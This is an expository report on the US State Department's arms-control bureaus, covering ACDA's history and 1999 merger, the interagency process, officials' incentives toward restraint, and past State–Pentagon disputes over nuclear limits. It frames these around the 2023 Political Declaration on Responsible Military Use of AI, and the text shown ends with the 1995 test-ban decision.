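# The State Department's arms-control bureaus and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

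## What are the State Department's arms-control bureaus, and what can they decide?

The State Department's arms-control bureaus negotiate limits on weapons with other governments, check whether those governments comply, and try to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading. They all report to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. Department staff call the Under Secretary's office "T" and the bureaus under it the "T family". The bureaus have worked mostly on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, but in 2023 one of the bureaus launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that other governments can endorse.

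That launch is one reason people who want limits on dangerous AI look to these offices. Another T family bureau paid for a study of catastrophic AI risk. At a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing, published as *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025), chairman Keith Self listed the control of emerging military technologies, including AI, among the duties of the bureau behind the declaration. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, keeps a profile of that bureau. The bureaus also appeal to these people because their officials negotiate limits on weapons, while most of the US security apparatus builds, buys or uses them. But officials pursue arms control for quite different reasons, and the bureaus need other departments' agreement for nearly everything they do.

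### Restraint, advantage and how to tell them apart

Restraint means accepting limits on one's own weapons or conduct, usually in return for limits on others. For example, New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, required both countries to reduce their nuclear forces. Advantage means improving one's position relative to rivals, including through rules that mainly bind them. James Goodby, a diplomat who worked on nuclear test-ban talks under President Kennedy, gives an example in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. In 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted the four nuclear powers to declare that they would not pass nuclear weapons technology to anyone else. Rusk hoped this would deter or slow China's development of its first bomb, and the United States would have kept all its weapons.

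Verification means checking that the other side complies, and disagreement over it can be enough to prevent a treaty. In the test-ban talks, the United States had asked for twenty on-site inspections a year of suspicious underground tremors, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. A confidence-building measure is less demanding. It lowers the chance that one state will misread another, without limiting any weapon. Mallory Stewart, then the head of the bureau that launched the AI declaration, described one to Kimball and Giacomo (2024) in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. The United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of missile test launches, as China and Russia already did, but China had not accepted.

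A single agreement can both limit weapons and give one side an advantage. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground testing, where, as Goodby recounts, Soviet officials had thought the Western powers would have a technical edge. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara favored a wider ban, partly because the United States was ahead in the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* notes that negotiators can design limits to complement the forces the United States already plans to have. So the fact that an office negotiated a treaty is weak evidence about what the office wanted from it.

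### An agency of its own, 1961 to 1999

For most of the Cold War, a separate body, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), was mainly responsible for this work. Before ACDA, the State Department's disarmament specialists had worked since 1960 in what was effectively one of its bureaus. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1961) argued that the job needed more people, a wider range of skills and more authority, and asked for a new agency. Congress agreed and passed the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, *Public Law 87-297* (1961), that September.

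The law made ACDA's director the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state. The director's staff would prepare and manage US participation in negotiations, plan inspection systems and pay for research. That research could cover weapons of every kind and the effect of American security policies on the prospects for arms control, which gave ACDA grounds to question the country's own weapons programs. Michael Krepon, who worked at the agency under President Carter, recalls in *ACDA* that its officials warned the Nixon White House against missiles with multiple warheads and against nationwide missile defenses, which annoyed Nixon and the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger.

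Congress also limited the agency's power. The director acted "under the direction of the Secretary of State", arms-control policy had to fit national security policy as a whole, and only a treaty or a further law could oblige the United States to disarm. The idea still alarmed some people, including Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, who warned Congress that ACDA might become "a sort of bureau of beatniks". The White House responded by giving Lovett a part in the new agency and choosing a Republican to run it. Krepon remembers that ACDA "never felt independent" and that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy "seriously overmatched" it.

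After the Cold War, Senator Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, considered ACDA a superfluous relic, according to ADST (2016), a diplomatic oral history project. The State Department wanted to absorb the agency, as Secretary of State James Baker told Goodby in 1992. Vice President Gore rejected one such proposal, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, but the Clinton administration announced a merger in April 1997.

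The official explanation, in the State Department's *Reorganization Plan and Report Submitted by President Clinton to the Congress* (1998), was that ACDA's technical and negotiating skill would work better alongside State's regional knowledge. According to Krepon, Helms opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention and let it out of committee on condition that ACDA be merged into State. Krepon had argued for saving the agency, so his account is not neutral, but the two explanations are compatible because State had wanted the merger for years and Helms had the votes to force it. State absorbed ACDA on April 1, 1999. Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999) described it as a 38-year-old agency with 250 employees.

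In a briefing that Disarmament Diplomacy printed as *Absorption of ACDA Into State Department* (1999), John Holum, ACDA's last director, said the merger preserved independent advocacy, which had been the main reason for a separate agency. The under secretary would still attend top-level meetings and could disagree there with the secretary of state. But the under secretary would reach the president "through the Secretary", whereas Kennedy had promised ACDA's director direct access, with only a duty to tell the secretary what advice the president had received. Krepon thinks Helms was right to expect that arms control would lose influence.

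### The three bureaus of 2023

The under secretary's post is older than the merger, and its origins lie elsewhere. It began as a job coordinating military aid and took its arms-control title only in May 1994, according to the Office of the Historian's *Under Secretaries of State for Arms Control and International Security Affairs*. In 2023 Bonnie Jenkins held it and supervised three bureaus:

- Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) negotiated arms-control agreements and judged whether other states were honoring them. By early 2024 it had a new name, Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS).
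- International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) worked to keep weapons of mass destruction, missiles and sensitive technology out of the wrong hands.
- Political-Military Affairs handled arms sales, military aid and everyday liaison with the Pentagon.

The same under secretary oversaw both arms limits and arms sales. AVC's own duties were also mixed. Its 2022 mission statement, on the State Department's page *Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance*, included helping allies to field missile defenses alongside treaties and transparency. Thomas DiNanno, the current under secretary, said in his Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), that ADS and ISN were "often at odds" before the department merged them in July 2025. He was defending that merger, which is a reason to discount the remark a little.

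Self told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Congress had written only the post of assistant secretary at the head of AVC into law. ISN had no statutory basis, so secretaries of state were free to rearrange most of the two bureaus' structure.

T also had little influence within the department. *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (Schwartz and Wier 2025), written by two former deputy assistant secretaries, reports that in fiscal year 2024 the under secretary had the smallest staff of any policy under secretary, and that the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger. State gives the most weight to the bureaus that manage relations with particular regions and countries, and Schwartz and Wier write that these bureaus sidelined T. They cite the Biden administration's decision in its last days to take three Indian nuclear organizations off an export-control list, although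 India had not offered them for international inspection. They think a stronger T might have prevented this. An arms-control proposal can therefore be blocked inside the State Department before it reaches the Pentagon.

### From a draft to a delegation's instructions

A proposal that survives goes into the interagency process, in which departments debate and approve a US position before anyone presents it abroad. Daalder and Destler (2001), in *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council*, call arms control almost unique among security issues in drawing on every major security agency. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, assess how a limit would affect American forces. The Department of Energy represents the nuclear weapons laboratories. Intelligence agencies estimate whether they could detect cheating. Each agency gives or withholds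 its clearance, meaning its sign-off on the text.

The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, manages the argument between departments. Christopher Ford, who led ISN in the first Trump administration, describes the usual process in *Whither the U.S. Nuclear Policy Process?* (2025). Working-level officials meet first, then assistant secretaries, then the deputy heads of departments, then the heads themselves. Each committee settles what it can and sends the rest up. The final step is a meeting of the NSC itself, chaired by the president.

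The 1963 test ban is an example of this process. ACDA had the role that the T family's bureaus have now, and an older body, the Committee of Principals, did the work of the modern committees. The details come from Goodby.

In the summer of 1962 ACDA's staff drafted two treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and one banning all but underground tests. The Committee of Principals had to approve both. Its members spent most of their time on inspections under the total ban and approved the limited treaty without much discussion, perhaps because hardly anyone believed the Soviets would accept it. The Joint Chiefs supported the limited treaty. The leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs and later became part of the Department of Energy, broadly supported it too, and the CIA thought it could monitor compliance. American and British negotiators presented both texts in Geneva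 on August 27, and the Soviet delegation rejected both.

In March 1963 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, urged Kennedy to revive the talks. The State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs was suspicious, and Kennedy's first reply to Macmillan followed his advice. ACDA then sent the White House its own draft of a joint letter to Khrushchev. Kennedy adopted some changes from it, and Rusk got the declaration on the spread of nuclear weapons included. The letter, sent on April 15, offered to send envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted.

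On July 9 the NSC met for half an hour to consider instructions for the American envoy, Averell Harriman. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that the chiefs, as individual heads of their services, now believed the limited treaty was not in the national interest, and he asked for a new review. McNamara objected, and Rusk replied that the time for review had passed. Kennedy continued the discussion with the three men in the Oval Office, and Harriman went to Moscow still seeking the treaty. Talks from July 15 to July 25 produced an agreement that followed the text from the previous August. The Senate still had to consent, as it must for any treaty.

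ACDA's main power in these events was to propose. It had a text ready when the Soviets changed their minds, and without one the Moscow talks could hardly have finished so fast. Other agencies could delay its proposals, and a review of the kind Taylor wanted might have added months. The president could also put off acting on its advice. ACDA's director twice recommended in 1962 that the United States suspend atmospheric tests, but Kennedy didn't announce such a step until June 1963.

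Goodby, who took part in the events, thinks that without ACDA the key decisions would probably have slipped into Kennedy's expected second term, but he credits Macmillan's pressure with much the same effect. The case supports a narrower claim, that a small office can matter a good deal when the president is already inclined to agree with it. Under a president who is not, even the chief negotiator can be sidelined. Krepon describes how Gerard Smith, who ran ACDA and led the first strategic arms talks under Nixon, did not know about moves Kissinger was making privately with Moscow.

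The modern bureaus inherited these constraints, and officials from other departments often join their negotiations. When Stewart held arms-control talks with a Chinese counterpart in November 2023, the American delegation deliberately included officials from several agencies, as Stewart explained to Kimball and Giacomo.

The interagency process may no longer work this way. In October 2025, Ford said the second Trump administration had "largely gutted" the NSC. Insiders had told Ford that NSC staff needed written permission to convene even the assistant secretaries, that such meetings were therefore rare, and that policy came from a handful of advisers around the president. Ford left government in 2021 and was relying partly on what others said. If this description is right, the bureaus can still draft proposals but have lost the usual route for getting them to a president.

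## What would make an arms-control office favor restraint?

The bureaus can rarely act without other departments, but their officials choose what to propose. That choice depends on the law, promotions, the president's appointees, and the reactions officials expect from the Pentagon and Congress. Most of these pressures can push officials toward restraint or away from it.

Political scientists study such pressures as bureaucratic politics. Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* argues that an apparently planned attempt to influence another country may be a "shaky compromise" between rivals inside the US government. According to E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Halperin and Graham Allison also held that senior officials care most about the health of their organization. That health depends partly on keeping influence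 and partly on fulfilling the organization's missions. The two can conflict in an arms-control bureau, where proposing limits fulfills the mission but officials may lose influence if they keep proposing limits that other departments reject.

### The legal mission

The statutory mission favors restraint. The purpose of the arms-control chapter in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title is still to reduce and control armaments, "looking toward ultimate world disarmament". Its definition of arms control covers "armaments of all kinds", which is broad enough to include weapons that use AI. But the definition also includes identifying, inspecting and verifying weapons under an international agreement, so officials can do arms control in the legal sense without limiting any weapons.

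When Congress abolished ACDA, it deleted the requirement that arms-control policy fit national security policy as a whole, which had explicitly limited restraint. It also deleted the statement that a central organization with primary responsibility for arms control could best make that policy, which had been the case for a dedicated office. ACDA's functions now belong to the secretary of state, under the president's direction.

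Congress was more specific about compliance. In 1999 it wrote an assistant secretary's post into the U.S. Code, made supervising verification and compliance the principal job, and gave the holder a place in the interagency groups that deal with them. The secretary of defense can exclude the assistant secretary from meetings on exceptionally sensitive Pentagon information, but Congress must receive written notice. The listed duties are about checking agreements, and none requires the assistant secretary to seek a new one.

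### What counts as success

A negotiator's clearest success is a signed treaty, but that can take years, and for a non-binding text the nearest equivalent is a long list of supporters. In April 2024 Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that 54 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration, that 14 observer states had come to a recent meeting, and that the bureau hoped for more. Stewart described a US-led campaign against destructive antisatellite missile tests in similar terms, saying that 155 countries had supported a UN resolution and 37 had gone further with national statements or laws. The United States had given up those tests itself, so a long list of supporters can accompany real restraint. But the number of supporters doesn't measure how much any government gave up, and an undemanding text is easier to endorse.

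Compliance officials succeed by finding violations. The U.S. Code requires the department's annual compliance report to keep discussing each significant problem until it is resolved. This work can support a treaty, because senators are more likely to accept limits if they trust the government to catch cheating. It can also be used to justify leaving one, depending largely on what the president wants to do with the findings.

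The same expertise affects treaties that don't exist yet. Under the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance*, the secretary must tell Congress how far any concluded agreement can be verified. Stewart said the United States was not against binding rules for new technologies but needed to be able to ensure compliance first. Stewart added that governments had no standard definition of AI and that the technology changed too quickly to fix in a treaty. These difficulties are real, but an official could raise them against almost any limit on software.

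Compliance work can restrain the United States too, if officials apply it to American conduct. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) called ACDA's legal expertise the government's "conscience" on domestic compliance.

### Careers and appointees

Foreign Service officers, the State Department's career diplomats, move between posts, so those in arms-control jobs have reason to avoid annoying the regional bureaus where they may want to work next. Thomas Graham, a former senior ACDA official, told a Senate subcommittee in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (2008) that State's primary mission is good relations with other countries, and that pressing Pakistan over nuclear weapons or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty can damage them. Officials usually put the short-term relationship first. This can discourage officers from exposing violations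 as much as from demanding limits.

The best evidence on how this works comes from the human rights bureau that State set up in 1977, which Drezner (2000) studied in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*. In 1979 the bureau had only twenty people. Regional bureaus withheld cables from it, and capable Foreign Service officers stayed away because those who worked there were not getting promoted. Under President Reagan, the bureau's head, Elliott Abrams, made sure that officers would not lose promotions by serving there, and the quality of its staff improved. Although the administration had dropped economic rights from the bureau's mission, most of the statistical studies Drezner cites found a stronger link between US aid and human rights under Reagan than under Carter.

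Drezner concludes that a separate agency can protect its founding idea but has trouble persuading anyone else to adopt it. A bureau inside a larger department is more likely to lose or change its idea, but if the idea survives, colleagues may adopt it. By this reasoning, the 1999 merger made the arms-control mission easier to dilute but also more likely to spread through State. Drezner named ACDA as a possible counterexample but did not test it. Graham's account suggests it may be one, because he credits ACDA, while it was separate, with winning the argument for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty over strong opposition from State.

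Promotions can also reward officers for reaching agreements, regardless of the agreements' merit. *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* (Malis and Thrall 2025) quotes Constance Freeman, a former economic officer, who attributed a promotion to her work on a tax treaty in India. Foreign Service officers must describe their most significant accomplishments every year, and a signed agreement is easy to describe. An officer who advised against signing a weak text would have less to report.

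Civil servants usually stay longer in one office, which gives them time to build expertise and perhaps an attachment to the mission. But they can also leave, and the Stimson Center reported that by 1992 experienced people in many areas had left ACDA, often for other parts of the executive branch.

Political appointees decide what happens to the work of both groups. Graham complained that President George W. Bush chose people who were not committed to arms control. In the administration's first few years, the United States rejected the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and ended an effort to build a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. State didn't reorganize the arms-control bureaus until 2005, so their structure can't explain those decisions. Graham wanted Congress to confirm only supporters of arms control to the top job. The conservative Heritage Foundation had the opposite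 worry about the Reagan years. It said State had tried behind the president's back to open talks with Moscow on limiting tests of space-based missile defenses.

High rank doesn't guarantee an appointee influence. Under the first President Bush, a small interagency committee called the "un-group" made many of the practical decisions on arms control. According to the Stimson Center's *Does the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency Have a Future?*, ACDA's director outranked the committee's other members when attending but was not influential.

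### The Pentagon, Congress and outside groups

Much of the work on these pressures dates from the Cold War. In *Politics over Promise*, Miller (1984) found few studies of how to build political support for arms control, and singled out Duncan Clarke's work on the domestic side, including a 1979 book on ACDA, as notable. Miller called ACDA "a weak player in its own game". Few Pentagon offices gained anything from arms control, and presidents believed that the Senate would not approve a treaty without the Joint Chiefs' support.

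Officials who know this have a reason to leave out whatever the Pentagon will not accept. They may also have to offer something in return for its support. In 1972, Miller writes, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs backed the first strategic arms agreements with Moscow on the fairly explicit condition that the administration support a broad program of new strategic weapons. But Pentagon clearance can also help a limit get through the Senate, because the chiefs generally supported a finished agreement there once they had got what they wanted during the drafting.

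A non-binding declaration needs no Senate vote, so the Joint Chiefs lose the influence that such a vote would give them. Pentagon officials still have to clear the text, and they often have the relevant expertise. Goodby and Koplow's *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* points out that even in nuclear arms control, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, not State, has managed on-site inspections.

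The Pentagon has not always opposed the arms controllers as an institution. In 1993, when officials debated whether State should absorb ACDA, the Office of the Secretary of Defense favored a stronger, independent ACDA, and only State dissented, according to Graham. Graham doesn't explain the Pentagon's position. Defense officials may have valued the agency, or they may have preferred a small separate body to a more powerful State Department.

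Members of Congress regarded ACDA as their own creation and defended it for many years. Their support weakened after the Cold War, and the Republican majority elected in 1994 opposed the agency's independence. By early 1997 all four of its assistant directors had left, and Graham saw no prospect of getting replacements confirmed while Helms was chairman. Yet after the merger was agreed, Congress pressed State to turn a planned verification office into a full bureau, which shows that legislators can strengthen the staff who look for violations while weakening those who negotiate.

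Officials also have a reason to avoid treaties, because thirty-four senators can block one. Executive agreements don't need Senate consent, and political declarations are even easier to make. According to Malis and Thrall, executive agreements made up around 95 percent of US international legal commitments from 1989 to 2016.

Outside groups can both strengthen and weaken an office's incentive for restraint. *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025), a letter from Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, describes working with members of Congress to promote nuclear talks with Russia and China. It also announces that the group's members elected Bonnie Jenkins, the former under secretary, to its board, where she had served before taking office. Officials who expect to return to the arms-control community have a reason to keep its good opinion. But Kimball reports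 that many foundations have reduced their support for nuclear work or left the field.

On the other side, a speaker in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) compared arms-control agreements to household clutter and proposed to thank them for their service and "send them on their way". Neither camp is likely to have as much influence as the White House or the Pentagon. Drezner notes that foreign-policy interest groups are smaller, poorer and less organized than those in domestic policy.

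### Three explanations and what they predict

These incentives support three different accounts of what an arms-control office does.

The first possible explanation is that the office follows its mission, and its officials seek limits under any president because the law, their training and their colleagues all encourage them to. Graham recalls that for a long time only ACDA argued for extending a pause in nuclear testing, which fits this explanation, although he is an advocate for the agency.

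Stephen Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that officials "often do not stand where they sit", disputing the maxim among scholars of bureaucratic politics that an official's views depend on the office they hold. In 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense advocated diplomacy in Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives. Presidents choose the heads of departments, decide whose advice they hear, influence budgets, and dismiss officials who disagree with them for long enough.

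The second account is political direction, meaning that the office takes its position from the president and the appointees. The president can let the office weaken instead of giving it new orders. Drezner (2019) argues in *Present at the destruction* that the first Trump administration was better at weakening the foreign-policy bureaucracies it disliked than at building replacements.

Krasner allowed one exception, for issues the president ignores. Bureaus may then make policy to suit themselves, though they stay sensitive to the president's values. Krasner's examples were mostly cabinet members dealing with wars and crises, where presidential attention is greatest. A non-binding text on military AI might leave lower-level officials more room to make policy.

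In the third account, agreement-seeking, officials use that discretion to pursue a signed text, even one that ratifies what governments already do. Malis and Thrall studied more than 5,000 bilateral US agreements and found that better-staffed embassies signed more of them while the president was busy running for reelection. In those periods, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of officers at an embassy was associated with an increase of roughly 18 percentage points in the rate of signing, against a base of about 0.52 agreements per country every half-year. They also expect embassies to concede more than Washington would to close a deal. Their evidence is about embassies, so it only suggests how an arms-control bureau might behave.

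The three accounts predict different things:

| Explanation | Past disputes with the Pentagon | The declaration's wording | A change of president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Officials ask for tighter limits than the Pentagon wants, whoever is president | Promises that would make US forces stop or change something, or drafts showing that officials tried to include them | Career officials go on proposing limits, even if they lose more often |
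| Political direction | The office's position changes with presidents and appointees, and it sometimes resists limits that other agencies accept | Terms that match the White House's existing policy | The office drops or reverses its position while most of its career staff remain |
| Agreement-seeking | Officials push to close a deal and give ground on its terms | Broad promises that many governments can accept without changing what they do | Officials look for a text the new president will accept, and go on seeking signatures |

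Some evidence will fit more than one explanation. Under a president who favors limits, an office that follows its mission and an office that follows orders behave alike, so the office's behavior under a hostile or indifferent president is a better test. Even then, public silence doesn't prove that officials stopped wanting limits, because they may have argued in private and lost. Internal memos and memoirs are more informative than speeches.

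Weak wording in the declaration does not by itself show what the arms-control bureaus wanted. Officials may have chosen it to attract endorsers, or the Pentagon may have removed something stronger. Earlier drafts could settle this, especially if they show whether the terms softened before or during talks with foreign governments. Incentives may also differ within a bureau. A civil servant may be committed to the bureau's mission, a diplomat may need an agreement to get promoted, and an assistant secretary answers to the president.

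## When State and the Pentagon disagreed, which side wanted limits?

In eight episodes since 1981, the Pentagon usually opposed limits or wanted looser ones, but State did not reliably take the other side. In the 1990s, ACDA favored limits more steadily than State did. Since ACDA merged into State in 1999, some of the officials who inherited its work have led the opposition to treaties.

| Episode | State or ACDA | Pentagon | Who decided, and the outcome |
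|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Europe, 1981 | Both preferred zero missiles but would discuss higher equal numbers | Offer only zero | Reagan offered only zero; Moscow agreed to it in 1987 |
| Meaning of the ABM Treaty, 1985–87 | Secretary and arms-control adviser: keep to the strict reading for now. Legal Adviser: the looser one is correct | Adopt the looser reading and plan tests around it | Reagan accepted the looser reading in principle and kept to the strict one in practice |
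| Final nuclear tests, 1993 | Secretary of State: hold them. ACDA: extend the pause | Hold them | Clinton sided with the energy secretary; no tests |
| Small explosions under a test ban, 1995 | ACDA: against a 500-ton allowance. Several State officials: for it | For it | Clinton chose a total ban; the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Some State officials: join | Keep mines for Korea and self-destructing mines | Clinton refused to sign |
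| Biological weapons protocol and ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Under Secretary Bolton: reject one and leave the other | Leave the ABM Treaty; wary of inspections | Bush did both |
| INF and Open Skies treaties, 2019–20 | Arms-control leaders defended leaving | Divided over time on Open Skies | Trump left both |
| New START, 2026 | Under Secretary DiNanno: no longer in the national interest | No public disagreement | The treaty expired |

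### Missiles in Europe, 1981

In 1981 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO planned to respond with 572 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. Talks on these weapons were due to open in Geneva on November 30.

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, championed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The idea came from Europe, according to Time, but Perle extended it to the SS-20s in Soviet Asia, because crews could move them west. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took it to the White House. At State, Secretary Alexander Haig and Richard Burt, who ran the politico-military bureau, wanted more room to compromise. Haig said the offer was "not negotiable". History News Network quotes him as saying it would look like "a frivolous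 propaganda exercise".

The CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a staff memo written two days before the NSC met, reports that Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs wanted to propose only a ceiling of zero. State and ACDA also named zero as the preferred result, but wanted to tell the Soviets from the outset that the United States would consider equal ceilings of up to 572. Reagan chose zero in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 15* (1981). Weinberger also wanted to demand that the Soviets dismantle a shorter-range missile, but the Joint Chiefs sided with State against him. He apparently lost that argument, since the directive does not list the missile.

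So the Pentagon asked for the tighter limit, at least on paper. But the CIA memo reports a general consensus, left out of the official briefing paper, that no agreement could be both acceptable to Moscow and good for American security. The aims that mattered were keeping allied governments willing to host the missiles and persuading the public that the Soviets were the obstacle. If State and ACDA shared that view, their flexibility doesn't show that they expected to limit anything. Perle also risked little by offering to cancel the missiles. According to the memo, he doubted the allies would ever accept them and thought other weapons, such as sea-based cruise missiles, made more military sense.

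Officials have since disagreed about the motive for the offer. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that some described it as a way to make the talks fail so that deployment could proceed, while others, including Reagan and Perle, denied this. A speaker in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) recalls that people saw the proposal as sabotage, but that "we ended up with zero". The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated the missiles on both sides, after NATO had begun its deployment and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. An offer can therefore become a real limit when the other side accepts it, even if it was insincere or at least convenient.

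### The meaning of the ABM Treaty, 1985

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. In 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on such defenses, including space-based weapons. The treaty banned developing and testing space-based defenses, but an attached statement dealt separately with systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. Under the narrow reading, which US officials had given Congress and the allies, the ban covered these systems too. The broad reading allowed the United States to develop and test them in space and prohibited only deployment.

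The national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading on television on October 6, 1985. In a briefing memo for Reagan, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) explained that officials had found this reading while exploring how far SDI research could go under the treaty. The officials had started from what the program might need.

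Paul Nitze, the arms-control adviser to Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz, objected the next day. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, he told McFarlane that the Pentagon was "strongly in favor" of claiming the new freedom at once, but that the planned five-year, $26 billion program fit within the narrow reading. The change would also anger Congress and the allies. It might undercut the American accusation that a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty, because that accusation depended on reading the text in light of its general purpose. Nitze thought the law was ambiguous and wanted to keep the broad reading in reserve in case the Soviets went on violating the treaty. He was not arguing that the United States should give up space weapons.

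Many European NATO members opposed the new reading, which helped Nitze's side. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, complained that the new reading would gut it. Later that month Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading even though it considered the broader one justified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*.

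The legal case for the broad reading came partly from inside State. Abraham Sofaer, the department's Legal Adviser, told the NSC staff that the president could adopt it once satisfied that it was legally correct and that no other legal obstacle remained. He added in *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the “Broad” View* that the work needed for a final decision was well advanced. At a 1987 press conference, Sofaer and Nitze defended the broad reading by arguing that Soviet negotiators had never bound themselves to the narrow one, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record of the Senate's approval and reached the opposite conclusion. His committee approved a bill that would let Congress veto any test outside the narrow reading.

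Weinberger kept pressing, asking Reagan for permission to "immediately restructure the SDI program" around the broad reading, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*. Nitze doubted this was necessary. In *Broad Interpretation*, a memo to Shultz, he pointed out that under current plans the next orbital experiment would test only sensors, and that its designers had kept within the narrow reading.

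State's leaders held SDI back partly to keep it as a bargaining chip. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, Perle and some of the NSC staff suspected Nitze of wanting to give up SDI for an arms agreement. He was in fact seeking a bargain that linked missile defenses to offensive weapons.

### Nuclear tests, 1993 to 1995

In October 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear testing for nine months. The law required a permanent halt by September 30, 1996, if other countries had stopped by then. It allowed up to fifteen tests before that date to fix specific safety and reliability problems. By spring 1993 the NSC staff, working mostly with the weapons laboratories and the Pentagon, had prepared a decision for President Clinton that called for all fifteen tests.

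Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, would not approve the tests until she had heard the arguments. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who spoke against them at a meeting O'Leary called, found the case for testing weak. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel 2019) explains that the only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was an explosive less likely to go off in an accident, which the Navy had already refused to put in its missile warheads. The laboratories did not seem to have specific worries about the reliability of any weapon. As von Hippel remembers it, one laboratory director then told O'Leary, in effect, that they could accept a halt if they got as much money for not testing as for testing.

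O'Leary took her conclusion to the NSC, where the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of state all opposed it. Clinton agreed with her and announced on July 3 that the tests would not go ahead. Von Hippel heard about the NSC discussion secondhand, but if the account is right, State and the Pentagon argued for testing while the head of the department that builds nuclear weapons argued against it. Graham recalls that ACDA also wanted the pause to continue.

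Negotiations on a permanent test ban began in Geneva in 1994, and officials had to decide how small an explosion the treaty should forbid. The US position allowed experiments with a yield of up to four pounds of TNT, while Russia wanted to allow ten tons. The Pentagon first supported tests of up to a kiloton, or 1,000 tons, and then proposed 500 tons as a compromise. ACDA and the Energy Department formally opposed the compromise, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute. Robert Bell, who handled arms control on the NSC staff, and several important State Department officials supported it. Bell hoped it would end a dispute among the five recognized nuclear powers about what the treaty should cover.

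State's position was not unusual for the time. Von Hippel, who worked in the White House science office from September 1993 to December 1994, wrote in *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995) that the department "tends to follow the Pentagon's lead" on arms control. A former Pentagon official, then the under secretary in what is now the T family's top post, had twice persuaded the secretary of state to recommend abolishing ACDA.

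Clinton again overruled the Pentagon, but the arms controllers had a lot of help. O'Leary had commissioned a study from the JASON group of scientific advisers, who concluded in August 1995 that small nuclear explosions would add little to the stockpile's safety. Campaigners persuaded 137 members of Congress to sign letters calling for a total ban. France, facing boycotts over its own plans to test, endorsed one on August 10. The next day, in *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) committed the United States to a "true zero yield" treaty. The Independent's *US backs end to nuclear testing* reported that this meant rejecting the Pentagon's request for 500-ton tests.

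Clinton explained the decision in a letter to President Yeltsin, now in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (1995). He wrote that states without nuclear weapons would refuse to sign a treaty that let the nuclear powers go on testing. If the treaty allowed everyone to run small tests, countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could use them to improve their weapons, which would not be "in our interests". Some governments had also complained that the four-pound limit would favor the United States. The total ban was a real concession, but it was also meant to keep other countries from catching up. When the Senate later considered the treaty, five of the seven reasons the White House gave for ratifying it concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

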